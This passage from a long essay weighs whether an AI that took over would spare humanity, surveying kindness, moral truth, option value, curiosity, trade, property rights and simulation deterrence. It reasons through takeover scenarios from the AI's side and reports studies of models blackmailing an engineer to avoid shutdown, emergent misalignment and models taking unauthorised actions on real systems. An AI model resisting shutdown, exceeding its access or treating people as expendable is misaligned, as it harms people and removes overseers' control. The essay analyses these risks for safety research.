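Some reasons to spare people might persuade an AI and still leave them miserable. One reader of the 2023 letter worried that its arguments replace a risk of extinction with a risk of enormous suffering, since they may not encourage an AI to give people lives worth living. An AI that wants human specimens needs living people, or perhaps only their brains. Beyman says the captives he recommends keeping would be unhappy for a few generations, and he considers this the plan's only real drawback.

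Turchin quotes a Reddit user who compared the ways an AI might treat humans to the ways people treat animals. It might leave humans mostly alone like wildlife, put them to work like horses, keep them for company like pets, or farm them like livestock. The farming would probably be for information of some kind, or at worst for brain tissue, although breeding whole humans for tissue would soon become unnecessary. Some people would stay alive in each case, but how they lived would depend on what the AI wanted from them.

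Turchin thinks a paperclip maximizer would have little reason to torture anyone. If it were keeping people to trade with aliens or with the owners of a simulation, hurting them would ruin the trade. Torture would be useful only as blackmail against a benevolent AI, and if benevolent AIs were almost impossible to build, there would be nobody to blackmail. But the AI would then also have fewer parties to trade with. People are valuable in a trade because someone powerful cares what happens to them, which also makes them valuable as hostages. Redwood Research warns that if an AI used people to make threats, the result would probably be worse than death.

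A good life for everyone would take more resources than bare survival, though still very few. Turchin asks the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to benevolence, which is 100,000 times his estimate for housing humanity in a space station. An AI that cared about people's welfare could easily spare this much. An AI that wanted only their information would have no reason to give people good lives, and could store the information without keeping anyone alive.

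## Would an AI care about people even slightly?

An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to keep all of them alive and treat them well, whereas one that only wanted something from them could get it from a few thousand captives or a store of scanned brains. An AI might care because training left it with a little kindness, or because it worked out that killing people is wrong and acted on that. Christiano and Soares argued about kindness in 2023, mostly by reasoning from human nature. Since then, researchers have tested what real models value and whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

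### One kind species

Christiano uses "slight kindness" to mean concern for what weaker beings want, rather than a liking for how they look. If people cared only about how cows looked, they would happily replace them with better-looking artificial ones, but he thinks people also care a little about what the actual cows want. Although people still kill cows in enormous numbers, Christiano responds that they gain something from it and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

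Christiano's main evidence is still the single case of humanity. One objection is that any species could pick one of its own quirks and decide that other minds must share it, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake about art, since people only think to ask whether an AI will like art because they like it themselves. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves.

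If he is right, a single case can be strong evidence. Suppose that either half of all intelligent minds are slightly kind or only 1 in 1,000 is. The first mind we meet is 500 times as likely to be kind under the first possibility as under the second. If it is kind, someone who had given the first possibility a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 83 per cent.

But kindness might also be common among animals that evolved to live in groups and rare among AIs. This hypothesis predicts human kindness just as well as the hypothesis that kindness is common everywhere. Suppose each of the two starts at 1 per cent, and the remaining 98 per cent goes to kindness being rare everywhere. Observing human kindness then raises the chance that an AI would be kind from 0.6 per cent to about 23 per cent. If the hypothesis about group-living animals starts at 10 per cent instead, the chance ends up below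 5 per cent. One case is therefore enough to make kindness in an AI a serious possibility, but its probability depends on what made humans kind and whether AI training has anything similar.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly. Kindness helped our ancestors win allies, but a reputation for honesty can also win allies, without anyone adopting another's goals. People may also understand one another with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining somebody else's pain hurts a little. An AI might predict people's behaviour in a quite different way and never develop that reaction. Soares offers this only as an example of how a different kind of mind could respond differently to the same training.

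Christiano replies that AIs have their own possible causes of kindness. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to do things that people like, whereas no one deliberately tried to make humans kind as they evolved. He was impressed by one item on Yudkowsky's list, which is that evolution had mostly stopped reshaping people by the time they were clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter and might eventually train the kindness out of it. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training, which is more likely for a generous AI than for one that is only slightly kind.

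Another participant in these debates thought both men were considering too wide a range of minds. The first very powerful AIs will probably be based on language models, which learn from human writing, so the relevant question is whether that kind of AI would be slightly kind and would stay kind once it could revise its own goals.

### Many ways to help

Soares called Christiano's idea "pseudokindness" because satisfying a weak agent's preferences could mean many things. For example, an AI that tries to give a baby what it wants might or might not let the baby grow up.

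He also doubted that humans are kind in this sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would want to teach it about friendship too. This objection applies even if sparing people takes few resources, because an AI that had set aside a billionth of its resources for people would still have to choose between people as they are and some altered version that it prefers.

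Christiano answered that people trying to help someone usually find out whether the help is welcome and try something else if it isn't. He accepted that some utilitarians might "help" in a way most people would consider as bad as murder, but he thought that was unusual. Another reader pointed out that anybody worried about ruining the aliens' lives could leave them alone.

Soares said his worry was subtler, that people's preferences are not very consistent, so they might agree to every change an AI offered and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange led him to take somewhat more seriously the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it liked, and he thought Christiano's argument might support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Christiano thought the arguments against kindness could lower its probability to about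 50 per cent or somewhat less, but that putting it near zero "seems like a joke".

Another critic of Christiano argued that humans learned to care for one another well because, over thousands of years, the recipients of clumsy kindness complained and could often force those responsible to change. Nobody could force an AI that had taken over to change. This is a good reason to expect a slightly kind AI to treat people badly in some respects. It is a weaker reason to expect the AI to kill them, because the wish to stay alive is about the easiest human preference to recognise.

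### Kindness after reflection

An AI might start out with some kindness and lose it through reflection. One participant expected this to happen even to him. He thought that after enough reflection he would stop giving special weight to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 and would care as much about all the others who could exist instead. He compared this to losing belief in gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that future people did nothing for the spirits that made the crops grow, but those people would have stopped finding "spirits" a useful concept, without becoming any harsher. An AI might likewise stop finding "existing agents" and "preferences" useful concepts.

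Christiano thought this described utilitarians better than most people, and did not believe that humanity would lose 99 per cent of its kindness by thinking for longer. The comparison is also imperfect because people stopped making offerings to spirits when they decided there were no spirits, whereas humans would still exist after an AI had revised its concepts.

Another reply was that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it currently found horrifying. This assumes that the AI can foresee where its changes will lead, and that a very small motive would influence the redesign. If removing its kindness made the rest of its thinking even slightly simpler, the AI would keep that kindness only if it valued it enough to accept the extra complexity.

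### The argument from moral truth

An AI with no kindness might still conclude that killing people is wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky list this common hope in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among the questions that the book answers. The argument is that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, just as some numbers are prime. On this view, a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering such truths, so it would learn that it ought not to wipe out humanity and wouldn't do it.

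The argument needs three separate claims: that there are moral truths an AI could discover, that they favour keeping humans, and that the AI would act on them. Its probability is:

P(there are moral truths) × P(they favour keeping humans, if there are any) × P(the AI acts on them, if both hold)

With an even chance at each step, the result is 12.5 per cent.

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether moral truths exist, and even if they do, they might not protect people. If the right thing to do is to create as much happiness as possible, an AI that discovered this and acted on it might kill everyone and replace them with digital minds that were happier and used less energy. But if killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it does, an AI that did what was right would have to leave people alone.

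There might also be different moral truths about who should rule and who should live. Soares thinks the computer scientist Richard Sutton mistakenly assumes that whatever smart AIs decide to do will be good. Christiano thought this misrepresented Sutton, who had told him that, other things being equal, it would be better to hand the future to human uploads than to AIs. In Christiano's account, Sutton's objection is to a society that keeps AIs as slaves. Someone could share that objection and still think it would be wrong for the AIs to kill their former masters.

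The third claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. According to that thesis, a very intelligent agent could know what is right and not care. An anthropologist can learn all a society's food taboos, predict which meals would shock people, and still eat those meals at home. An AI might likewise know more about ethics than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict what philosophers will say.

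Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it. If so, the AI in this example has not made a moral judgement. But that doesn't help people, because the AI can still know everything it needs for its own purposes without making one.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that such an AI is possible, not that people are likely to build one. Developers might train an AI to want to do whatever is right, and since sparing people takes so few resources, even a slight wish to do right would be enough if the other two claims were true. But that wish would have to come from training, as kindness would. The argument from moral truth therefore fails for an AI that cares only about its own goals, and evidence that training had failed to produce one of these motives would also be evidence against the other.

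### Choosing between lives

Experiments on today's models give some idea of which motives training produces. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. There were 500 outcomes in all, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that value fluctuates, and fitted this formula to the models' choices:

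P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference between the two values into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model chooses like somebody with a single, consistent scale of values. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time.

Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues found were ugly. They compared different numbers of lives and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. The model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

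This apparent bias is not evidence of indifference. Even if GPT-4o values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one, that is still far more than enough for it to spare people if doing so took a billionth of its resources. However, the models had to choose between two options, so even a model that hardly cared about people would have ranked them. The rankings also don't show how much else a model would give up for people, which is what an AI would have to decide after a takeover.

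The formula for comparing numbers of lives raises another problem. It gives N lives a value of:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of value. If an AI valued humanity as a whole this way, going from one person to 5,000 would be worth more than a third as much as going from one person to 8 billion. It would get much of what it wanted from people by keeping the few thousand captives Beyman recommended, though it would still have some reason to keep the rest.

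Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in future, which would help preserve a kind motive but also a cruel one. Their values were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much of the same data. MacAskill hoped that at least a tiny fraction of AIs would care a little, but if all the AIs learned their values from the same data, a thousand of them might offer hardly more protection than one.

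### Training that carries over

A model's current values will protect people only if those values still guide it in situations its training never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic by putting models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, would serve the model's goals. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three such tests.

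Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though the user faced the ethical problem in them and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader test of behaviour.

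Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a similar experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

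These results are the most encouraging for anyone who hopes that a slight concern for people would survive in a new situation. But the tests measure harmful acts, and a model can refuse to blackmail someone without caring about them. The researchers also have no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models become more capable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a little evidence on this. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The jump from those models to an AI that could defeat humanity is presumably much bigger.

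Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of its training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse on closely related tests, but this effect tended to disappear once OpenAI had trained the model to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. These results may conflict with Anthropic's partly because of the training that came afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless, so the effect of their documents didn't have to survive training aimed at something else. A small kind motive would have to survive such training in an AI built mainly to be capable.

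Results also vary between models. In an OpenAI experiment, rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They got the same result with one open model but much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

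Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers can learn less about its motives from what it writes.

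Part of the difficulty may be that an AI's good behaviour belongs to a character it plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. After further training, models also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thought than when they asked "what do you think". If kindness belongs to the Claude character, it may not protect people from an AI that has stopped playing that character, as an AI in the middle of a takeover might have.

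### When bad training spreads

Bad behaviour can spread from one setting to others too. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, cite several experiments in which models trained on a narrow set of examples then misbehaved in many unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then said in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans. Even training on a set of biographical facts that each look innocent can have this kind of effect.

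A model that says such things may only be playing a villain, with no lasting wish to harm anyone. But these experiments count against Christiano's picture of many loosely related preferences. If a model's attitude to people were only loosely related to how it writes code, training it to write bad code shouldn't have turned it against people. Anthropic's success with ethical advice also suggests that a model's dispositions change together, though in that case for the better.

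The evidence that alignment training generalises poorly suggests instead that an AI's dispositions are fairly separate. This only partly supports Christiano's argument, because a kind motive may then survive but apply only in conversations with users, not when the AI is deciding whether to boil the oceans.

Recent accidents show what can happen when an AI's concern for others conflicts with its task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In all these cases, the testers deliberately ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to a "willingness to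 take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Whatever concern these models had for other people was not enough to stop them, but the incidents don't show whether it would have been enough if respecting those people's systems had barely interfered with the task.

### Kind AIs may not take over

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

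Even if he is right about current models, that may be weak evidence of how an AI would behave after a takeover, because an AI that cared deeply about people would probably not take over. Suppose 80 per cent of the powerful AIs that people might build are so kind that they would never take over, 10 per cent are slightly kind, and 10 per cent don't care about people at all. Then 90 per cent of the AIs care at least slightly. But if the last two groups are equally likely to take over, only half of the AIs that take over care at least slightly. If slight kindness makes an AI half as likely to take over, that share falls to a third.

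AIs could therefore do better and better on tests of good behaviour while people's chances of surviving a takeover stayed the same or got worse. Suppose training turned slightly kind AIs into very kind ones and had no effect on indifferent ones. Takeovers would become rarer, which would make people safer overall. But a larger share of the remaining takeovers would be by AIs that didn't care about people, so people would be less likely to survive if one happened.

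An AI might also take over because it cares about people, if it believed they were about to destroy themselves or that it could govern them better. It would then have a strong reason to keep them alive, but it might also have firm ideas about how they should live, and nobody could overrule it.

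## Would an AI keep people for their future use or their variety?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them in case they later proved useful. The 2023 letter opens with this argument from option value. Economists have studied the same kind of decision since the 1970s, usually about forests rather than people.

### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who don't know what the forests will be worth might use the average of the possible values. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

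The average is misleading because it leaves out the chance to learn something and then choose differently. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genes. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it has them and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. People who wait to find out can clear the forest if it has no valuable genes, so they get 320 or 140. People who commit to keeping it forever get 320 or 60. At even odds, waiting is worth 230 on average and committing is worth 190.

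The value of being able to decide later is therefore:

option value = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice made now

The second term refers to a choice that nobody will revise. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the difference is never negative, because somebody who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. But the difference is zero unless the act is irreversible, information will arrive, and that information could change the choice. Any loss from waiting must then be subtracted from the difference.

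Suppose that keeping humanity for a century costs an AI 1 unit, and that by the end of the century it will know whether people are useful. There is a 1 per cent chance that they will prove to be worth 500 units, after the AI has paid for their later upkeep. Otherwise they are worth nothing. If the AI kills everyone now, it gets 0. If it waits, it can expect:

0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4

So the AI waits, as it would for any chance above 1 in 500. But 99 times out of 100, it kills everyone a century later.

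If keeping people takes fewer resources, the AI waits longer before giving up on them, but their final chances barely improve. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of finding a use for people in the first century, half that in the second, and so on. With the figures above, it gives up after three centuries. If a century's upkeep took only a billionth of its resources and the use were worth a thousandth of them, it would continue for fourteen centuries, but the chance that it ever finds a use would rise only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent. An AI that could find out in an afternoon whether it has a use for people would need to keep them only that long to do so.

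A stored record can remove even the delay. Turchin estimates that a small group of people would need a space base of a few thousand tons, but a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humanity. If that information would give the AI the full 500 units, it saves 1 unit by killing everyone and keeping the record. If the record is incomplete, living people in the example would have to provide at least 100 of the 500 units to be worth keeping, since 1 per cent of 100 is 1. The AI would therefore still gain by killing them if the record captured more than 80 per cent of the benefit.

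How the AI learns also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. An AI might learn more about people by taking some of them apart than by watching them. It would need only a sample, but the rest would then be less protected by its ignorance.

In practice, option value may matter less than the ordinary value of whatever is at risk. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but affected the decision much less than conventional questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The equivalent question for an AI is whether people have any use that machines don't, and the 1 per cent chance used in the example is only an assumption.

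An AI that has no idea how people might be useful has some reason to keep all of them in roughly their present condition, because it doesn't know what it can safely change. Once it learns more, it may need only a few thousand. This protection would last only while the AI remained ignorant, which may not be long for a superintelligence.

### Information that cannot be rebuilt

People could be useful to an AI because they know or embody things it couldn't reconstruct. Turchin suggests that the Earth may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe. Nobody can tell in advance which information will matter for long-term survival, so he advises the AI to preserve all of it. This would include information about human cultures. For example, an AI couldn't work out the grammar of an unwritten language after its last speaker had died, however much physics it knew.

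An AI could scan everyone before killing them, but it can record only what it knows how to measure. The naturalists who drew and described the dodo recorded nothing about its DNA, because nobody knew that DNA existed. Scientists have since recovered some dodo DNA from a specimen in Oxford. An original can therefore hold information that a description lacks, but the specimen was only a dried head and foot, so frozen bodies might serve an AI just as well as living people.

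An AI couldn't learn from frozen bodies what people would have done next. If it wanted to know how a real civilisation develops, it would have a reason to let one continue, at least until it could simulate one accurately. But it would be studying a civilisation it had already conquered. To see what people would have done without it, the AI would need to run a simulation or hide its presence very convincingly.

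Variety is a better reason than most uses for keeping many people, because a small group would leave out much of it. A random sample of 5,000 people would almost certainly include someone with a trait found in 1 person in 1,000, but would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including a trait found in 1 in a million. However, an AI could choose its sample carefully. If it kept 1,000 speakers of each of the roughly 7,000 living languages, it would have 7 million people, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of humanity, and almost everyone else would be dead. Those kept might form a lasting population, but their cultures would survive only if they went on living much as they do now.

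### The curious AI

Elon Musk made the best-known version of this argument when he launched xAI in 2023. He said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that the Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because programming in morality would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

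The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might keep people in tanks, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run simulations until it understood intelligent life in general, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

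He also doubts that anyone could train the right kind of curiosity. Suppose xAI rewarded a model whenever it seemed curious, and the model set out to find lost Mayan cities and study the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want to know exactly where every atom in the Solar System is, and the easiest way to be certain would be to empty the Solar System. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated, and humanity would die out even if the AI killed no one.

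Soares and Yudkowsky question whether a superintelligence would feel curious. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they point out that chess programs win without anything like a human player's determination. An AI could similarly investigate the world because doing so was useful, without finding it fascinating. If it did want fascinating minds, it could build better ones than ours, and it could keep a historical record by storing brains in amber or a digital file.

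*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* also objects to Musk's hope that an AI devoted to truth would be safe. It cites xAI's Grok model, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. This is good evidence that developers can't reliably get even the tone they want, but little evidence of what a truly curious AI would do with people.

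The objection that an AI would find something else more interesting than people is weaker if the AI is curious than if it has a taste for something like symmetry. A curious mind gets bored, so it doesn't spend everything on the most interesting thing. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, doing so need only be among the billion most interesting uses of a billionth. Humanity might well qualify, since it would be the only known civilisation that arose without the AI's help, especially if the AI had designed all the others. But there are far more than a billion possible minds the AI could study instead, and an exhibit on humanity wouldn't need eight billion people.

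An AI that valued variety in general might replace people with something that added more of it, as a collector who wants as many kinds of stamp as possible will swap a common stamp for a rare one. It might decide, for example, that Alexander's imaginary lizard-people added more to the universe than humans did. It might also alter people to make them differ more from one another. To be safe from this, people would need the AI to value them in particular and not trade them for more variety, which a love of variety gives it no reason to do.

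An AI motivated only by curiosity would therefore probably save at most a few million people, and possibly none. It might leave them undisturbed or experiment on them, for as long as they interested it more than the next experiment it could run instead.

### Trading with ants

People could be useful to an AI regardless of what it might discover later. They can already do things that other agents want, and they could offer to keep doing them in exchange for being left alive. A common reply is that "we don't trade with ants", but Katja Grace (2023) thinks this reply is mistaken about ants.

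Ants could do plenty of jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which a human cleaner might charge $35 an hour to do. People could steal the ants' food, but they can't get the ants' skilled work by force.

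She concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. If ants understood that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off. An AI could talk to people, so even very unskilled people could offer to move out of the way, which would save it the trouble of killing them.

Grace acknowledges an important difference in the other direction, which is that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. She expects people might still have "a bunch of niche uses for a while". One critic added that people can communicate with dogs and still don't trade with them as equals. The trainer of the dog that played Lassie kept the money and gave the dog biscuits, and people bred dogs from wolves to be more obliging.

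Moving out of the AI's way might save nearly everyone, if they had somewhere to go. If the AI wanted the whole surface of the Earth, people would have to ask it for shelter, which would take more resources than working around them. Trading their skills would save people with useful ones, and perhaps their families, until machines could do the work with fewer resources.

### Why a gain from trade may not be a living

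Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns is based on comparative advantage, a principle for working out who should do which job. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the principle doesn't determine how much the job will pay. It may therefore not guarantee people a permanent place in an economy run by AIs, even though it seems to.

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 songs in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or half a song. The AI gives up 10 chips for each song it makes, while the person gives up only 2. Both gain if the person sells songs to the AI for, say, 6 chips each. The person then gets 3 chips an hour instead of 1, and the AI gets half a song for 3 chips instead of 5.

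Suppose the land and energy needed to feed one person for a day could instead produce 200 chips for the AI. A person who works ten hours earns 30 chips, and would earn only 50 even at the highest price the AI would pay, 10 chips a song. If people have to buy their food in a market where AIs bid for the same land, they starve, even though every trade leaves them better off than not trading.

Some economic writers are more hopeful. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* against the fear that people will become as obsolete as horses, but he accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for farmland or electricity. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise. Part of its case is that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other people make.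 That may be a sensible forecast for an economy that people control, but people would no longer own the AIs after a takeover.

A person who owned the land could ignore wages and grow food on it. But then the AI has another choice, which is to take the land. Trade is better for the AI than seizure only if:

gains from trade + cost of seizing > value of what it could seize

In the example, the AI saves 20 chips a day by buying the person's songs and could make 200 from their land. It prefers trade only if seizing and holding the land would cost it more than 180 chips a day. A young AI might well face costs that high, since people could fight back, but a secure one wouldn't. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to pay people whom they can force to work. The AI would then keep as many slaves as it wanted, for as long as they produced more than their food was worth.

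### Respect for property

An AI that could seize people's land might still decide against it for economic reasons. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expropriation frightens everyone with something to lose. Alaska contains about $1 trillion of property outside federal ownership, and the other 49 states could presumably change the law and take it. They don't, because people elsewhere would fear they were next, and would work and invest less. AIs that took humanity's property would have the same reason to fear that other AIs would take theirs.

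Assadi wants people to give AIs property rights before any takeover, so that the AIs have a stake in the system. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he limits this to future AIs with lasting desires and says it would make little sense for a model like Claude 4.5 Opus. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, though both would prefer peace. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by attacking. This is a promising way to make a takeover less attractive, but it offers less protection after a takeover, when the AI no longer needs the trades.

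The argument from reputation can succeed even if robbing people would add very little to an AI's own risk of losing everything. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, an added risk of more than one in a billion is enough to make it worthwhile. But other AIs might not take the robbery of humans as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Soares and Yudkowsky note that humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored that of people from other cultures. European merchants went on honouring one another's contracts while their countries took land from Native Americans. AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting that of humans.

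Superintelligences might not need reputations. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Soares and Yudkowsky describe programs MIRI researchers wrote that could read one another's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots cooperate. If superintelligences could check one another's intentions this way, they would learn nothing further from how an AI had treated people. People can't check an AI this way, so it could be honest with other AIs and still cheat humans, just as a used-car dealer might be honest only with mechanics.

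The argument from property is therefore strongest if there are several AIs, they can't read one another's minds, and at least some of them fear they may one day need the protection of a rule against robbing the weak. Soares expects a single dominant AI, which would have nobody to reassure. If AIs did respect property for this reason, everyone who owned enough to live on could survive, along with anyone they supported. They could live freely and perhaps become rich, as long as the law lasted and they didn't sell their land to a much cleverer buyer.

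## Would an AI spare people because it might be watched?

An AI that ruled alone would have no rivals to reassure by respecting people's property, but it couldn't rule out being judged by unseen observers. They might be running its world as a simulation. They might be aliens, or humans in another branch of the universe who had built their own AI safely. This possibility could lead an AI to spare people even if it neither cared about them nor had any use for them, as long as someone else cared about people and could offer the AI something it wanted.

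### From Bostrom's argument to Nelson's promise

Nick Bostrom set out the simulation argument in 2003, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. A very advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of its own past. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that go on to do this, and N the average number of simulations each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is:

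fN ÷ (fN + 1)

If 1 civilisation in 1,000 ran a million simulations, each with as many people as a real civilisation, about 99.9 per cent of all people would be simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run such simulations, almost none of those that can run them want to, or we are almost certainly in one. He didn't claim to know which. We also can't infer from his argument what the simulators would want from the people or AIs inside.

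Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise supplied a motive for them. The friendly AI he hoped for would simulate rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, and the other posts on the same blog, worked out when this might succeed. He scored the reward an AI would get from seizing the world and disregarding people as 1, and the reward from seizing it but leaving people reasonably free as 0.999. If p is the chance that the AI is in Nelson's simulation, killing people earns it 1 only if its world is real. It does better by sparing them if:

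0.999 > 1 − p

So any chance above 1 in 1,000 that it is in a simulation is enough for the AI to spare people. The threshold is this low because the AI gives up almost nothing by sparing them if it is in the real world, but would lose everything by killing them in a simulation.

In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga considered a similar threat. Dr Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him with all the same experiences and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil can't tell which of the two he is and so should surrender, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't really have surrendered. He also admitted that no human would accept his own argument and that nobody had ever changed how they lived after reading Bostrom, and hoped only that an AI might reason differently.

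Nelson listed several ways his plan could fail. The AI might kill everyone before it thought about simulations. Its programmers might have given it an unshakeable belief that its world is real, or evolution-like training might have done so because the belief was useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself. Or it might care only about things outside any simulation, in which case switching off a simulated paperclip factory would be no loss to it. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

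He also proposed an "Open Promise", meant to avoid having to guess which promise would work best. People would wait until they had a friendly AI, ask it which promise would have been most effective in 2007, and keep that one. Bostrom named the general idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that takes the simulation argument seriously might behave as it thinks simulators would want, even if nobody is running a simulation.

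### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) sets out the most detailed version of the argument. In it, humanity builds an AI that shares its values, settles much of the universe, and then simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world. If that proves impossible, humanity could use real planets surrounded by a fake sky.

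When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. To pass, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and do so before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

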